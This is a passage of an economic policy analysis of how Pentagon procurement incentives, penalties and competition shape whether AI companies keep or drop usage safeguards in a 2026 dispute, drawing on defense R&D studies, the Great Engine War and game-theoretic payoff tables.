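When the Pentagon wants a major new weapon, it often holds a design competition, and the competitors pay for some of the research themselves. *Government Subsidies to Private Military R&D Investment* (Lichtenberg, 1988) restates an estimate of this effect from an earlier article. An extra $100 of sales to the government, mostly for defense, was associated with an extra $9.30 of a company's own research spending, compared with $1.70 for other sales.

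This suggests that companies do a lot to win a defense prize (v in the running example). But Lichtenberg found that the Pentagon also made the research cheaper. Contractors could charge part of their independent research (research that no contract required) to the government as overhead, up to a ceiling the two sides negotiated each year. Nearly every contractor spent more than its ceiling, so it seemed that the government would not reimburse an extra dollar of research.

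Lichtenberg used audit data on about 275 contractors for 1985 and 1986 to show that the ceilings rose with past spending. An extra dollar spent on research and bid preparation therefore brought back about 41 cents over the following years, compared with 7 or 8 cents from the federal research tax credit of the time. Lichtenberg could not tell how much of the extra research was due to this subsidy and how much to the prizes.

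A subsidy like this could weaken safeguards. If each company had to retrain its model before the award and the buyer covered 40 percent of the cost, company A in the earlier contest would weaken its safeguard to 0.67 instead of 0.8.

However, the Pentagon reimbursed a contractor's research in proportion to the Pentagon's share of the contractor's sales, which was about 70 percent across Lichtenberg's sample. Under the same formula, an AI company that made 2 percent of its sales to the Pentagon would get back about 1 cent per dollar of research spending. The $9.30 estimate also comes from companies that depended heavily on the Pentagon, so it probably overstates how hard an AI company would work for the same contract.

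### What a production contract is worth

Lichtenberg measured what companies spent to win. Rogerson (1989), in *Profit Regulation of Defense Contractors and Prizes for Innovation*, used stock prices to estimate what the winners of 12 major aerospace projects gained, and found that the prizes were large. Accounting profits are a less reliable guide. Boll (1999), in *Survey of DOD Profit Policy and Further Analysis of the Estimation Theory*, reports that government auditors found defense work about as profitable as commercial work in the late 1960s, but 120 percent more profitable in the early 1980s. Boll suspected that much of the difference came from how the auditors measured profit.

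Boll explains Rogerson's method with an example. Two companies each have an even chance of winning a $1 billion prize, so investors add $500 million to the value of each. When the Pentagon announces the winner, that company's value rises by $500 million and the loser's falls by the same amount. Adding the sizes of the two changes gives the value of the prize.

This method works only if investors gave the two firms even chances. If they had already given the winner an 80 percent chance, its value would rise by $200 million and the loser's would fall by $200 million, so the estimated prize would be $400 million. If the other firm had won instead, the estimate would be $1.6 billion. The average estimate, weighted by the chance of each result, would be $640 million, which is below the true prize of $1 billion.

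Boll applied the method to four missile contracts and got no conclusive results. For example, when Hughes beat McDonnell Douglas to a Tomahawk missile contract in 1994, the changes in the two companies' market values totaled $58 million. The work was expected to be worth about $2 billion eventually. The prize may have been 3 percent of that, but ordinary movements in the two share prices could easily have produced the $58 million.

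*The Mechanisms and Value of Competition for Major Weapon Systems* (Dominy, Arnold and colleagues, 2011) explains where such prizes come from. The company that develops a weapon is usually the only one that can make it, and it may sell the Pentagon a new batch every year for up to 20 years. Each batch has a fixed price, so if the company cuts its costs, it typically keeps the savings for a year or two, until the Pentagon learns the new costs and negotiates a lower price. The Pentagon can threaten this profit at any time by ordering fewer units.

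Companies will risk a lot of their own money for a prize like this. Seven teams reportedly spent about $100 million each on proposals for the fighter that became the F-22. Northrop, which reached the final round and lost, wrote off $139 million in 1989 and 1990.

The prize in the model should be the profit a company expects over the whole relationship, which can be much larger or smaller than the first contract. An analyst can't use Rogerson's method to measure this profit for the 2026 dispute because the method relies on share prices. Anthropic and OpenAI had no publicly traded shares in February, and a $200 million award is far too small to measurably affect Google's share price.

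### Long odds in small research contests

A large prize has less influence on a company that probably won't win it. The Small Business Innovation Research program (SBIR) pays small companies to develop products that the government might buy. In the Navy's version, companies show that an idea is feasible, then build a prototype, and then may get a contract to deliver the product. *An Empirical Model of R&D Procurement Contests* (Bhattacharya, 2017) uses Navy records from 2000 to 2012, in which about 83 percent of contests reached the prototype stage but only 8.8 percent led to a delivery contract.

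If three companies competed at the start, each would have about a 3 percent chance of winning the delivery contract. If company A had to weaken its safeguard at its own expense to enter at those odds, it would lower the safeguard only from 1 to 0.99. Four frontier AI companies received Pentagon awards in 2025, so their odds of further work were probably much better than that.

The Navy ran every contest in much the same way, so the records can't directly show what different rewards would have done. Bhattacharya instead built a model in which companies spend another dollar on research only if they expect at least a dollar back. A company that spends more on its prototype must therefore expect to create something more valuable. A summary in Microeconomic Insights reports two main results:

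- Companies keep about half of the surplus they create, which is the product's value to the Pentagon minus the cost of delivering it. (Bhattacharya's preliminary estimate in 2017 was higher, at 73 percent.)
- The prototype stage is more uncertain than the feasibility stage, so a company still faces considerable risk after it has passed the first test.

Bhattacharya then used the model to simulate other designs. Giving companies 61 percent of the surplus would raise the total surplus by about 11 percent, and letting more of them into the later stages would raise it by 25 percent. But the Pentagon would gain most by giving companies only 34 percent and cutting competition to about half its current level. In the published version, *An Empirical Model of R&D Procurement Contests* (2021), Bhattacharya concludes that simple changes could achieve up to half of the possible social gain but would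 leave the Pentagon worse off.

These results depend on companies calculating their spending correctly. They also concern products made specifically for the Navy, whereas an AI company can sell the same model elsewhere. Still, they suggest that a defense buyer has a reason to keep its rewards small. Threatening a penalty appeals to such a buyer because it costs little if every company complies.

### Open and tightly specified competitions

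The strongest causal evidence comes from *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024). From 2018, the Air Force ran two kinds of SBIR competition side by side. In conventional competitions, it asked for something specific, such as a replacement for silver paint on aircraft. In open competitions, companies could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need.

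Three evaluators scored each proposal independently, and the available budget determined how many won. A company just above the cutoff is much like one just below it, so a later difference between the two is probably due to the award. Howell and colleagues used this method, called a regression discontinuity design, to study 2,283 companies that entered between 2017 and 2019 with no previous SBIR award, and followed them until early 2023.

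| Later outcome | Effect of winning an open award | Effect of winning a conventional award |
|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside SBIR | +11.4 percentage points | No significant effect |
| Venture capital investment | +12 points | No significant effect |
| Patent | +8.9 points | Negative, weakly significant |
| Further SBIR awards | No effect | Positive, weakly significant |

The open awards had a larger effect than the conventional ones, even though they were worth about $50,000 each and the conventional ones about $150,000. The exact sizes of the effects are uncertain. For example, Howell and colleagues warn that the estimate for military contracts has a wide margin of error, although it stayed similar in many other versions of their analysis.

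Open competitions attracted younger companies, but this doesn't seem to explain the result. Among 507 companies that first applied to a conventional competition and later to an open one, winning the open award raised the chance of a military contract by 15 percentage points. Within the conventional program, awards on broader topics also led to more patents than awards on narrow ones.

A $50,000 award can have such effects because it gives a company a way to win much larger contracts. The weapons company Anduril got its first government contract through an open award in 2019 and had won at least $756 million in military contracts by the end of 2023.

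Howell and colleagues interpret the repeat awards to conventional winners as lock-in, where companies learn to rely on the program instead of selling finished products. Cohen (2026), summarizing a National Academies report, attributes repeat awards to accumulated capability instead. Comparing companies on either side of the cutoff partly answers this objection, because they were similarly capable when they applied. The winners could have become more capable by doing the work, but then they should also have won more military contracts outside the program, and they didn't. The lock-in interpretation therefore fits better, though the evidence for the repeat awards is fairly weak.

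In the model, the wording of a buyer's request can therefore matter as well as the payment. A buyer that describes a task and lets suppliers propose how to make the system safe might get better safeguards than one that dictates every term. This is only a guess, because the Air Force competitions differed in what companies could propose to build, not in who could limit its use. Lock-in is a more direct concern, because a company that has adapted its products to one buyer has more to lose by refusing that buyer's next request.

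### The Great Engine War

The Air Force's F-15 and F-16 fighters first used the same engine, the F100 from Pratt & Whitney. The airflow through an F100 could break down in flight, and sometimes the engine didn't recover until the pilot shut it off and restarted it. This was especially dangerous in the F-16, which has only one engine. Turbine parts also wore out early, partly because pilots changed the throttle far more often than the designers had expected.

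The Air Force had no other supplier, so in 1979 it began paying General Electric to adapt the F101, an engine for the B-1 bomber, for use in fighters. The new engine became the F110. Pratt & Whitney responded by improving the F100.

In 1983 the Air Force asked General Electric and Pratt & Whitney for bids, including six years of cost projections. Dominy and colleagues describe how it held the companies to those projections with fixed or capped prices from the first production batch. In early 1984 it gave General Electric about three-quarters of the first year's engines and Pratt & Whitney the rest. It then divided the orders again each year, and Pratt & Whitney won back part of its share.

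Both companies delivered more reliable engines with better warranties. *The Development of the F100-PW-220 and F110-GE-100 Engines* (Camm and Glennan, 1993) describes both programs as exceptionally successful. Small changes to existing engines made them much more durable, easier to operate and cheaper to maintain.

Camm and Glennan count competition as one of four causes. The others were the low technical risk of modifying existing engines, experienced managers, and contracts that specified how the companies did the development work instead of what they had to produce. Those contracts made progress easier to monitor. A buyer that can't measure an AI system's safety directly could similarly specify how the supplier tests it.

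It is harder to tell whether a second supplier saves money on the purchase itself. Most studies of weapons with two suppliers compare the prices the Pentagon paid with a prediction of what a single supplier would have charged. Dominy and colleagues report that all but one study in a 1990 review found substantial savings per unit, but the studies left out the cost of setting up the second supplier. A 1997 review argued that the savings disappear once that cost is included.

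Another study subtracted the start-up costs for 12 Navy programs and found net savings of at least 16 percent in the best ones. The F/A-18 fighter's engine had the second-lowest savings of the 12. The Navy had Pratt & Whitney build General Electric's design, and General Electric had little reason to give its rival detailed instructions.

The studies may also miss some savings. Suppliers without competitors often charged less than predicted just before a competition began, which suggests that the threat of competition alone lowered their prices. If so, counting only the savings made after the second supplier arrives understates how much competition saves the buyer.

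Replacing Claude was more like the Air Force's case than the Navy's, because OpenAI, Google and xAI already had models of their own. The Pentagon still had to approve those models for classified work and move users to them, but it didn't need Anthropic to teach anyone how to build Claude. That makes a rival AI supplier fairly cheap to create and a threat to switch easier to believe.

The Air Force used its new leverage to press for a more reliable product, which protected its own pilots, and it kept buying from Pratt & Whitney, whose engine had disappointed it. The company lost some orders but could win them back by fixing the engine. Anthropic's designation, by contrast, excluded it from national security systems altogether.

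Dividing orders also weakens the pressure on each supplier. Suppose the buyer in Table B gives a company that drops its safeguard alone 75 percent of the contract instead of all of it. The company then gains 2.5 from the buyer instead of 5, and still loses 6. The contract would have to be worth more than 24, instead of 12, for the buyer's reward alone to outweigh that loss. Dominy and colleagues similarly expect innovation to suffer when two suppliers share the production work.

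### The AI contract compared with Anthropic's revenue

If the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million of Anthropic's two-year agreement evenly, it would have paid $25 million a quarter. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) gives the company's revenue for the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, and the growth rates it reports imply revenue of about $4.7 billion for the first quarter of 2026, when Hegseth issued his ultimatum.

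| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue | $25 million as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | $1.4 billion | 1.8 percent |
| First quarter of 2026 | About $4.7 billion | 0.5 percent |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | 0.15 percent |

At the time of the ultimatum, losing 0.5 percent of its revenue from other customers would have cost Anthropic as much as losing the contract. By the third quarter, 0.15 percent would have been enough. As an AI company grows, a contract of fixed size matters less to it, but a penalty that scares off other customers can do more damage. A richer company is therefore not necessarily harder for the buyer to pressure.

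A loss of $2 billion, the low end of what Anthropic told the court it might lose in 2026, would be about 6 percent of its revenue for the first nine months of the year. That seems possible if many defense contractors stopped using Claude and some of their suppliers did too. Anthropic grew rapidly, but it might have grown faster without the government's measures, so its growth doesn't show that they were harmless.

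The direct prize looks small beside these possible losses. The main counterargument is that the $200 million was only for prototypes, and later production contracts could make the prize as important as the penalty. Suppose that keeping the Pentagon's goodwill also gave Anthropic a 10 percent chance of production work. For the whole prize to match a $2 billion loss, that work would have to be worth $18 billion, about what the Pentagon committed under all its agreements of this kind in fiscal 2024. AI purchases could reach that level over a decade, and a chance above 10 percent would lower the amount needed.

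The same figures roughly show how much Anthropic valued its two limits. If it saw a 25 percent chance of losing $2 billion, refusing cost it an expected $500 million plus whatever remained of the contract. It must have valued the limits at more than that, counting any staff and customers it expected to keep by refusing. At a 5 percent chance, the $500 million falls to $100 million. The estimate therefore depends more on the company's beliefs about the penalty than on the exact value of the contract.

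These comparisons use revenue because neither side has published the contract's profit. They also apply to a large company with many other customers. For a small firm that gets half its revenue from the Pentagon, the contract itself could easily be the largest incentive, as it was for many suppliers in the older studies.

### Data that would measure dropped safeguards

To estimate how companies respond when a buyer objects to a safeguard, researchers would need records that link the buyer's request to a change in the product or its terms. Several kinds would help:

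- Bids that price the same model with and without a limit on use. If a company asked for $12 million without the limit and $10 million with it, the difference would give an estimate of what dropping the limit costs the company.
- Results from one fixed set of test requests, run on a company's military and commercial models before and after an award. These would show how far the company weakened its refusals, and whether the change spread to other customers.
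- The date on which each AI contract gained "any lawful use" language. Officials had 180 days to add it, so some suppliers probably faced the demand months before others. If safeguards weakened first at the companies that faced it first, the demand would be a more likely cause than a general trend.
- Scores from competitions that require this language. Researchers could compare the later safeguards of companies that narrowly won with those of companies that narrowly lost, as Howell and colleagues did for patents and contracts.

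Four frontier labs are too few for a statistical comparison, so the last two methods would work better for the many smaller companies that sell AI products to the military. But many of these companies build on a frontier lab's model and may have few safeguards of their own to drop. Researchers would also need the Pentagon to share the scores and the names of the losing companies, which it doesn't publish, as the Air Force did for Howell and colleagues.

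## Test what one company can do alone

A company that wants to keep its safeguard can arrange to lose more if it drops the safeguard, earn more from other customers, become harder to replace, or stay out of military work. The thresholds below apply to a company that acts alone, and the running example uses v = 10, c = 4, h = 2 and p = 6. Under Table C's terms, the buyer penalizes a lone holdout but still buys if both companies keep their safeguards. Under Table D's terms, the buyer buys nothing if both companies keep them.

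| Measure | Number it changes | Table C | Table D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding itself | Its cost of dropping, c | Above 9, Keep is dominant | Above 9, Keep is dominant |
| Earning more elsewhere | A lone holdout's gain from other customers | Above 5, Keep is dominant | Above 5, one drops and one holds out |
| Being hard to replace | The chance that the buyer carries out the penalty | Below 1/6, Keep is dominant | Below 1/6, one drops and one holds out |
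| Staying out | The penalty, if the buyer spares companies that never sell to it | If the rival drops, it gets −2, not −8 | The same |

### Binding itself

Suppose a seller would accept 10 for a machine and a buyer would pay up to 20. Both would accept any price in between, and each knows that the other would give way rather than lose the deal. Now suppose the seller has signed a contract with a third party that costs it 15 if it sells for less than 19. The seller would now lose money on any price below 19, so the buyer has to pay at least that much or go without. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote that in bargaining "freedom may be freedom to capitulate," and in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* he traces this idea to his time in graduate school.

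This works only if the buyer can see the constraint and the seller can't undo it. The seller also has to act before the buyer binds itself, which the Pentagon partly did with Hegseth's January memo. If both sides have bound themselves, there is no deal, and the side with better alternatives loses less.

In Table D, a company whose rival has dropped its safeguard gains 11 from the buyer by dropping its own. Keep is therefore dominant only if c + h is above 11, which requires raising c from 4 to more than 9. If the company thinks the penalty is only 50% likely, the threshold falls to 8. It can't fall further, because a company that drops alone still wins the whole contract.

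In Table C, a rival that sees the company can't drop its safeguard does best by keeping its own (it gets 5, or 4 if it drops), so one company's commitment can save both safeguards. The buyer can undo this by paying the rival a bonus of just over 1 to drop. In Table D, the rival drops its safeguard anyway. The committed company keeps its own but gets −8, instead of the −3 it would have had if both had dropped theirs. A penalty can no longer change its choice, but a buyer with several suppliers may still punish it to warn the others.

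### Promises, staff and trustees

A published promise raises c only by what the company would lose by breaking it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that, from September 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that commitment on February 24, 2026, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum.

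Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to build the strongest protections. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead," according to Semafor. In Gan's model, too, one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule.

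In the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a clear lead, or if all its close competitors have strong protections and it needs time to match them. In both cases, it would lose relatively little ground by delaying. It can also change the policy easily. The chief executive and one other officer propose a change, the board approves it after consulting a trust, and the company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect.

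Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now give no weight to any lab's safety promises. If that view spreads, new promises will raise c less, because a company loses little by breaking a promise that nobody believed.

The policy covers catastrophic risks, so it never included the two limits that the Pentagon wanted removed. Anthropic refused to give up those limits two days after it gave up the pause commitment. Both commitments were public, so publication alone can't explain why the company kept only one. The more likely explanation is that a pause could have lost Anthropic its place in the whole market, while keeping the limits risked losing one customer and incurring whatever penalty the company expected.

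Staff can raise c by threatening to leave. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) compares two revolts at Google over military AI. In 2018 thousands of employees signed a petition against Project Maven, several resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract. In 2026 close to 600 employees signed a letter against a classified deal, and the number later grew to about a thousand, but Google went ahead with the deal.

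Employees told Nolan that layoffs had weakened their position. A former employee who resigned over Maven said Google had also shut down the internal social network and many of the mailing lists that staff could use to organize. Some staff hadn't heard about the 2026 deal, because Google never clearly announced it. All of this lowers c. But p had also risen, because Google had seen what happened to Anthropic. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the change was due to the staff's weaker position.

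A company can also give outsiders power over its decisions. The journalist Nick Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes the share structure in Anthropic's October filing to sell shares to the public. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects most of the board. The seven co-founders own a company that holds a single share with 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else.

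This protects the founders from shareholders who might want them to accept a lucrative contract. It doesn't stop the founders from accepting one themselves, and they would have trouble telling the Pentagon that their owners forbid it. The trust might be a stronger constraint, but Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule it. He also sees it as a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. The agreement that governs the trust was not public in early October, according to the LessWrong writer loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, and a buyer has little reason to give way to a constraint it can't read.

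The company could bind itself more firmly by protecting a limit on use the way the trust's special share is protected. According to loops' reading of the pre-filing charter, turning that share into an ordinary one requires the trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes of shareholders. A lock like that would raise c a lot, but it would also make the limit hard to change even when there are good reasons to. Anthropic may want to relax its weapons limit one day, since that limit rests largely on the unreliability of today's models.

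### Earning more from other customers

In Table C, a company that keeps the safeguard while its rival drops it gets −8, and a company that drops it along with its rival gets −3. If other customers add more than 5 to the lone holdout's payoff, each company does better by keeping the safeguard, whatever its rival does. In Table D, the same gain makes keeping the better choice only when the rival drops. If the rival keeps, dropping still wins the whole contract, so one company drops and the other holds out. Keeping becomes dominant in Table D only if other customers also add more than 4 to each company's payoff when both keep. That seems less likely, because a company gets more attention for refusing when its rival has given in.

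The required gain shrinks if the penalty is uncertain. At an even chance, a gain above 2 is enough when the rival drops.

In early 2026, some users left ChatGPT over OpenAI's deal, but a brief surge in subscribers would replace little of the revenue a holdout could lose. At $20 a month each, Anthropic would need about 420,000 new subscribers who stayed to replace the $100 million a year that its Pentagon agreement could have brought in, and more than 8 million to make up for a $2 billion loss in one year.

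Anthropic's revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026. Mowshowitz notes from the filing that growth slowed in the third quarter, and he expects it to pick up again. Whatever drove this growth has lasted, but the totals combine customers who admired the refusal with those who wanted better models. A fairer measure would compare customers who joined in late February and March with those who joined in January, by the share still paying six months later. Those figures don't seem to be public.

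The buyer can also attack a company's outside revenue. At a March hearing, Anthropic's lawyer said at least 100 customers, from drug companies to financial technology firms, had asked to pause or cancel their contracts, according to Axios' *AI policy's new power center*. A company whose other customers also sell to the Pentagon may lose outside revenue just when it needs it.

Cash reserves help a company absorb a loss, but they don't affect whether keeping a safeguard pays better than dropping it. Mowshowitz counts $131 billion on hand at Anthropic, so it could easily survive a $2 billion loss, but it has that money either way. The company also has large bills to meet, including $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, according to *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026).

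Other governments could also be customers. Axios reported in April that British counterparts of the National Security Agency (NSA) have said they have access to Anthropic's Mythos model through the UK's AI Security Institute. A foreign contract adds to the holdout's gain just as a commercial one does. But allies often want equipment that works with American systems. NATO, for example, bought its own version of Maven Smart System in 2025. A supplier that the Pentagon excludes could therefore lose some allied business too.

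### Being hard to replace

The buyer loses more by excluding a company if that company's model is better than its rivals'. Suppose the buyer loses 1 for every month it goes without company A's model or an equally good replacement, and gains 10 from removing A's limit. The buyer then gains by excluding A if it can replace the model in less than ten months. If replacement takes longer, A has good reason to doubt the buyer's threat to exclude it. Keep is dominant in Table C once A puts the chance of a penalty below 1/6. For Keep to be dominant in Table D, A also has to doubt that the buyer would go without AI if both companies kept their safeguards.

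In spring 2026, Anthropic's lead looked long enough. Joe Saunders, who runs a government contractor, estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months, according to a Reuters report carried by Air Force Times. Palantir had to rebuild parts of its Maven software. Some Pentagon staff went back to searching large datasets with Microsoft Excel, and others delayed switching from Claude because they were still using it to build automated workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to delay, expecting a settlement before the deadline.

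The Pentagon stopped using Claude by early October, about seven months after the order and later than its August target, according to a BBC report summarized in 정 (2026), *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*. In the example, the buyer goes ahead if the wait is seven months but not if it is 12. A buyer can also shorten the wait, since certification is partly its own procedure and the board set up by the January memo can waive some requirements.

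Dependence encourages a buyer to look for alternatives. After Pentagon leaders realized how much they relied on Claude, Michael contacted OpenAI, and the Pentagon brought in xAI and tried to get Google's models cleared for classified work. Ma reports that Michael wanted to offer every lab identical terms so that the military would always have a backup. By August 31, Grok and ChatGPT had joined Google's Gemini on the Pentagon's internal platform (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

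It is hard to tell how much quality the Pentagon lost. One official told Vincent that he or she could get as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. But the official partly blamed the government platform, which didn't let users build agents or connect the AI to their inboxes. A different model with those features might have closed much of the gap.

A company that gains a new lead can win back some government users, as Anthropic did when the NSA used Mythos despite the designation. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reports that Anthropic had given only about 40 organizations access because the model could attack computer systems, and that even officials who disliked the company conceded that its tools could help national security.

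But the designation and the plan to remove Claude both stayed in place. In the running example, the buyer was making some purchases from a lone holdout while still penalizing it. Those purchases would have to be worth more than 5 to the holdout to offset the full penalty, and they would last only until a rival offered something similar. Michael said in September that the leading model changes every month, "maybe every week." He had an interest in making suppliers sound interchangeable, but a company that relies on having the leading model has to keep improving it to stay ahead.

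### Staying out of military work

A company that never sells to the military gives the buyer less reason to punish it. If its rival drops and the buyer doesn't punish the company, it gets −2, which is its share of the harm from the rival's drop. It would get −3 if it also dropped, and −8 if it held out and was penalized. A penalty above 1 on companies that stay away would make dropping the better choice.

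Google came close to this strategy after 2018. Its executives had played down Maven as a $9 million contract, but the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year, according to The Intercept (2018). Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons. The Pentagon doesn't seem to have retaliated, and it later gave Google a small contract for processing aerial imagery (Poulson, 2023, *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*).

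Google's withdrawal from Project Maven didn't end its contribution right away. Its algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan until its contract ended in 2019, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's history of the project. The Maven team then kept using the algorithms while another company maintained them. In early 2020, Apple bought that company and stopped the work.

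Microsoft received about $30 million for Maven work that began in 2019, and Amazon about $20 million for work that began in 2020, according to DatacenterDynamics. Palantir started on the project in 2018, while Google was still under contract, and built the prototype that became Maven Smart System. Palantir had a $91.2 million Maven contract from September 2020 to November 2022. Poulson therefore doubts the common story that Palantir and the weapons company Anduril simply took over from Google.

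In February 2025 Google removed its promise on weapons and surveillance from its public website, less than seven years after making it. By April 2026 it had agreed to let the military use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose." A company loses little by staying out while the contracts are small and the buyer is indifferent, but either condition can change.

### When another supplier takes the work

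The usual objection to one company refusing the work is that it will just go to a less careful supplier. Project Maven gives this objection some support, since it continued after Google left and by 2026 served every branch of the US armed forces.

Suppose a company with a two-year contract can stay and run filters that stop half of the uses it objects to. If it leaves and a supplier with no filters replaces it immediately, the number of those uses doubles. If the replacement takes seven months, about 71 percent of the uses that would occur without filters still happen, compared with 50 percent if the company stays. Delay alone would justify leaving only if it lasted more than a year. But if the replacement takes seven months and runs equally good filters, leaving cuts the figure to about 35 percent.

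So the effect of turning down work depends heavily on which company takes it instead. Legal experts told Nolan that Google's terms looked more permissive than OpenAI's, partly because Google has to adjust its filters when the government asks. One of them, Charlie Bullock, cautioned that OpenAI had published less of its contract. On this evidence, a lab would do less damage by leaving work to OpenAI than by leaving it to Google.

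Supporters of refusing can point to four effects that the objection leaves out.

A Project Maven team member claimed that Google's resistance delayed putting AI on drone camera feeds, and that without the delay, ten Afghan civilians killed in a US drone strike in Kabul would still be alive. If he is right, Google's refusal did slow the buyer. But Maven's early software was wrong in more than half of its detections, which could also explain slow adoption. The project's planned and actual deployment dates would help settle this, but its budget is classified and it has long been exempt from public records requests.

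When a company refuses a government buyer's demand, the refusal can make that demand public. Anthropic's refusal led to court filings that described both sides' positions, while Google agreed quietly and some of its own staff didn't know a deal existed. But unless legislators, staff or customers act on what they learn, a refusal does little more than move the work to another company.

With one fewer bidder, the others can charge more, and the buyer may then buy less. The Maven records show no clear sign of this. The payments found for Microsoft and Amazon total far less than Google had expected to earn, although they may cover only part of the work. For 2026, the best test would compare what the Pentagon paid Anthropic with what it now pays other labs for the same classified tasks, including the cost of switching. Four strong competitors probably kept any price increase small.

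Within months of Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks, so companies do copy one another. But no customer was threatening to punish them for it. Companies also followed one another in accepting "any lawful use" terms, which loosened restrictions. After OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted such terms, Google could argue that it was hardly the only company to do so.

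OpenAI may still have benefited from Anthropic's refusal, because the Pentagon needed a replacement quickly and had a reason to accept some stated limits. Google signed about two months later, when the Pentagon had more choice, and seems to have got weaker limits. Drafts from both negotiations would show whether either company asked for the limits Anthropic had refused to give up, and whether the Pentagon's answer changed once it had a second supplier.

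## Test what companies can do together

When a company refuses alone, a rival can take the work. Under Table D's terms, both companies drop their safeguards and get −3 each, although they would get 0 each if both refused. They might get 5 each if the buyer then accepted the safeguards. A natural solution is for the companies to agree that neither will drop its safeguards.

### How large a fine the agreement needs

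A promise alone won't hold in Table D, because a company that breaks it gets 4 instead of 0. The companies could agree that any member that drops its safeguard pays a fine, separate from the buyer's penalty on holdouts.

| Members' fine | Both keep | Drop alone | Keep alone | Both drop | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Table D) | 0 | 4 | −8 | −3 | Both drop |
| 4.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −8 | −7.5 | Both keep, or both drop |
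| 6 | 0 | −2 | −8 | −9 | Both keep |

With a fine above 4, neither company gains by dropping its safeguard while its rival keeps one. Both dropping remains an equilibrium until the fine exceeds 5, because a company whose rival has dropped is 5 worse off, before counting the fine, if it keeps its own safeguard. Between 4 and 5, the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. With a fine of 4.5, a company keeps its safeguard if it thinks its rival is less than 50 percent likely to drop. With a fine of 4.1, it does so only if it thinks the likelihood is below 10 percent.

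The same thresholds apply to larger groups, but an agreement can hurt its members if a capable supplier stays outside it. Suppose a third company never joins and drops its safeguard. The buyer can then penalize the two members for keeping theirs, leaving each with −8. If all three had dropped their safeguards, each would have got about −6.7. A fine above 5 would still hold the members to the agreement, even though it leaves them worse off. Sam Altman expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer whatever the Pentagon wanted.

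It is also unclear who would collect the fine. The companies could write it into a contract, but courts generally won't enforce an agreement that breaks antitrust law. An industry body could hold deposits from its members and take the fine from those, but it would face the same legal problem.

Companies can also deter cheating by threatening to retaliate, which doesn't require anyone to collect a penalty. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that the threat of a future race can give firms a reason to hold back now. In the running example, suppose the contract comes up every year, and once one company breaks the agreement, the other does too from the next year on. A company that cheats gains 4 in the first year but loses 3 in every later year, so it does better by keeping the agreement if it values next year's payoff at more than 57 percent of this year's. Most companies would, but one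 that expects the AI race to be decided within a year or two might not.

### Noticing a secret drop

Fines and retaliation work only if the other members find out about a drop. If they have a 50 percent chance of discovering it, the fine has to be above 8 to make joint keeping stable and above 10 to make it the only equilibrium. If a drop stays hidden for a second year, the threshold for retaliation to work rises from 57 percent to 76 percent.

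A company can easily hide a drop in safety because its contract may be classified and rivals can't test the version of its model that runs on a military network. The buyer can also cause a false alarm by hinting to each company that the other has already signed.

An auditor with a security clearance could help with both problems by reading each member's government contracts, running the same test requests on each military model, and reporting only whether the agreed limits were still in place. But the buyer could block the inspection because it controls the clearances and the networks.

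### A boycott of a government customer

Antitrust law is the main legal obstacle to companies acting together. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled on a case in which sellers had jointly refused to serve a government.

The District of Columbia had to provide lawyers for criminal defendants who couldn't afford one. About 100 lawyers in private practice took most of the court-appointed cases and earned almost all their income from them. The city could pay them at most $30 an hour for time in court and $20 for other work. They asked for at least $35, but a bill to raise the rates failed, and in August 1983 the mayor said there was no money.

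About 100 lawyers then agreed to take no new cases after September 6 unless the city raised their pay. About 90 percent of the regulars stopped. Nobody could replace them, and within ten days key officials thought the criminal justice system was close to collapse. The mayor offered $35 at once and promised to support $45 and $55 later. The council unanimously approved the $35 rate on September 20, and the lawyers began taking cases again the next day.

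The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law, filed a complaint. An administrative judge found the facts proven but wanted to dismiss the case, because city officials recognized that better pay would attract more lawyers and improve the defense of poor clients. The FTC disagreed and noted that the boycott would cost the city another $4 million to $5 million a year. An appeals court then ruled that the FTC had to show that the lawyers had significant market power, because the boycott was partly a political message.

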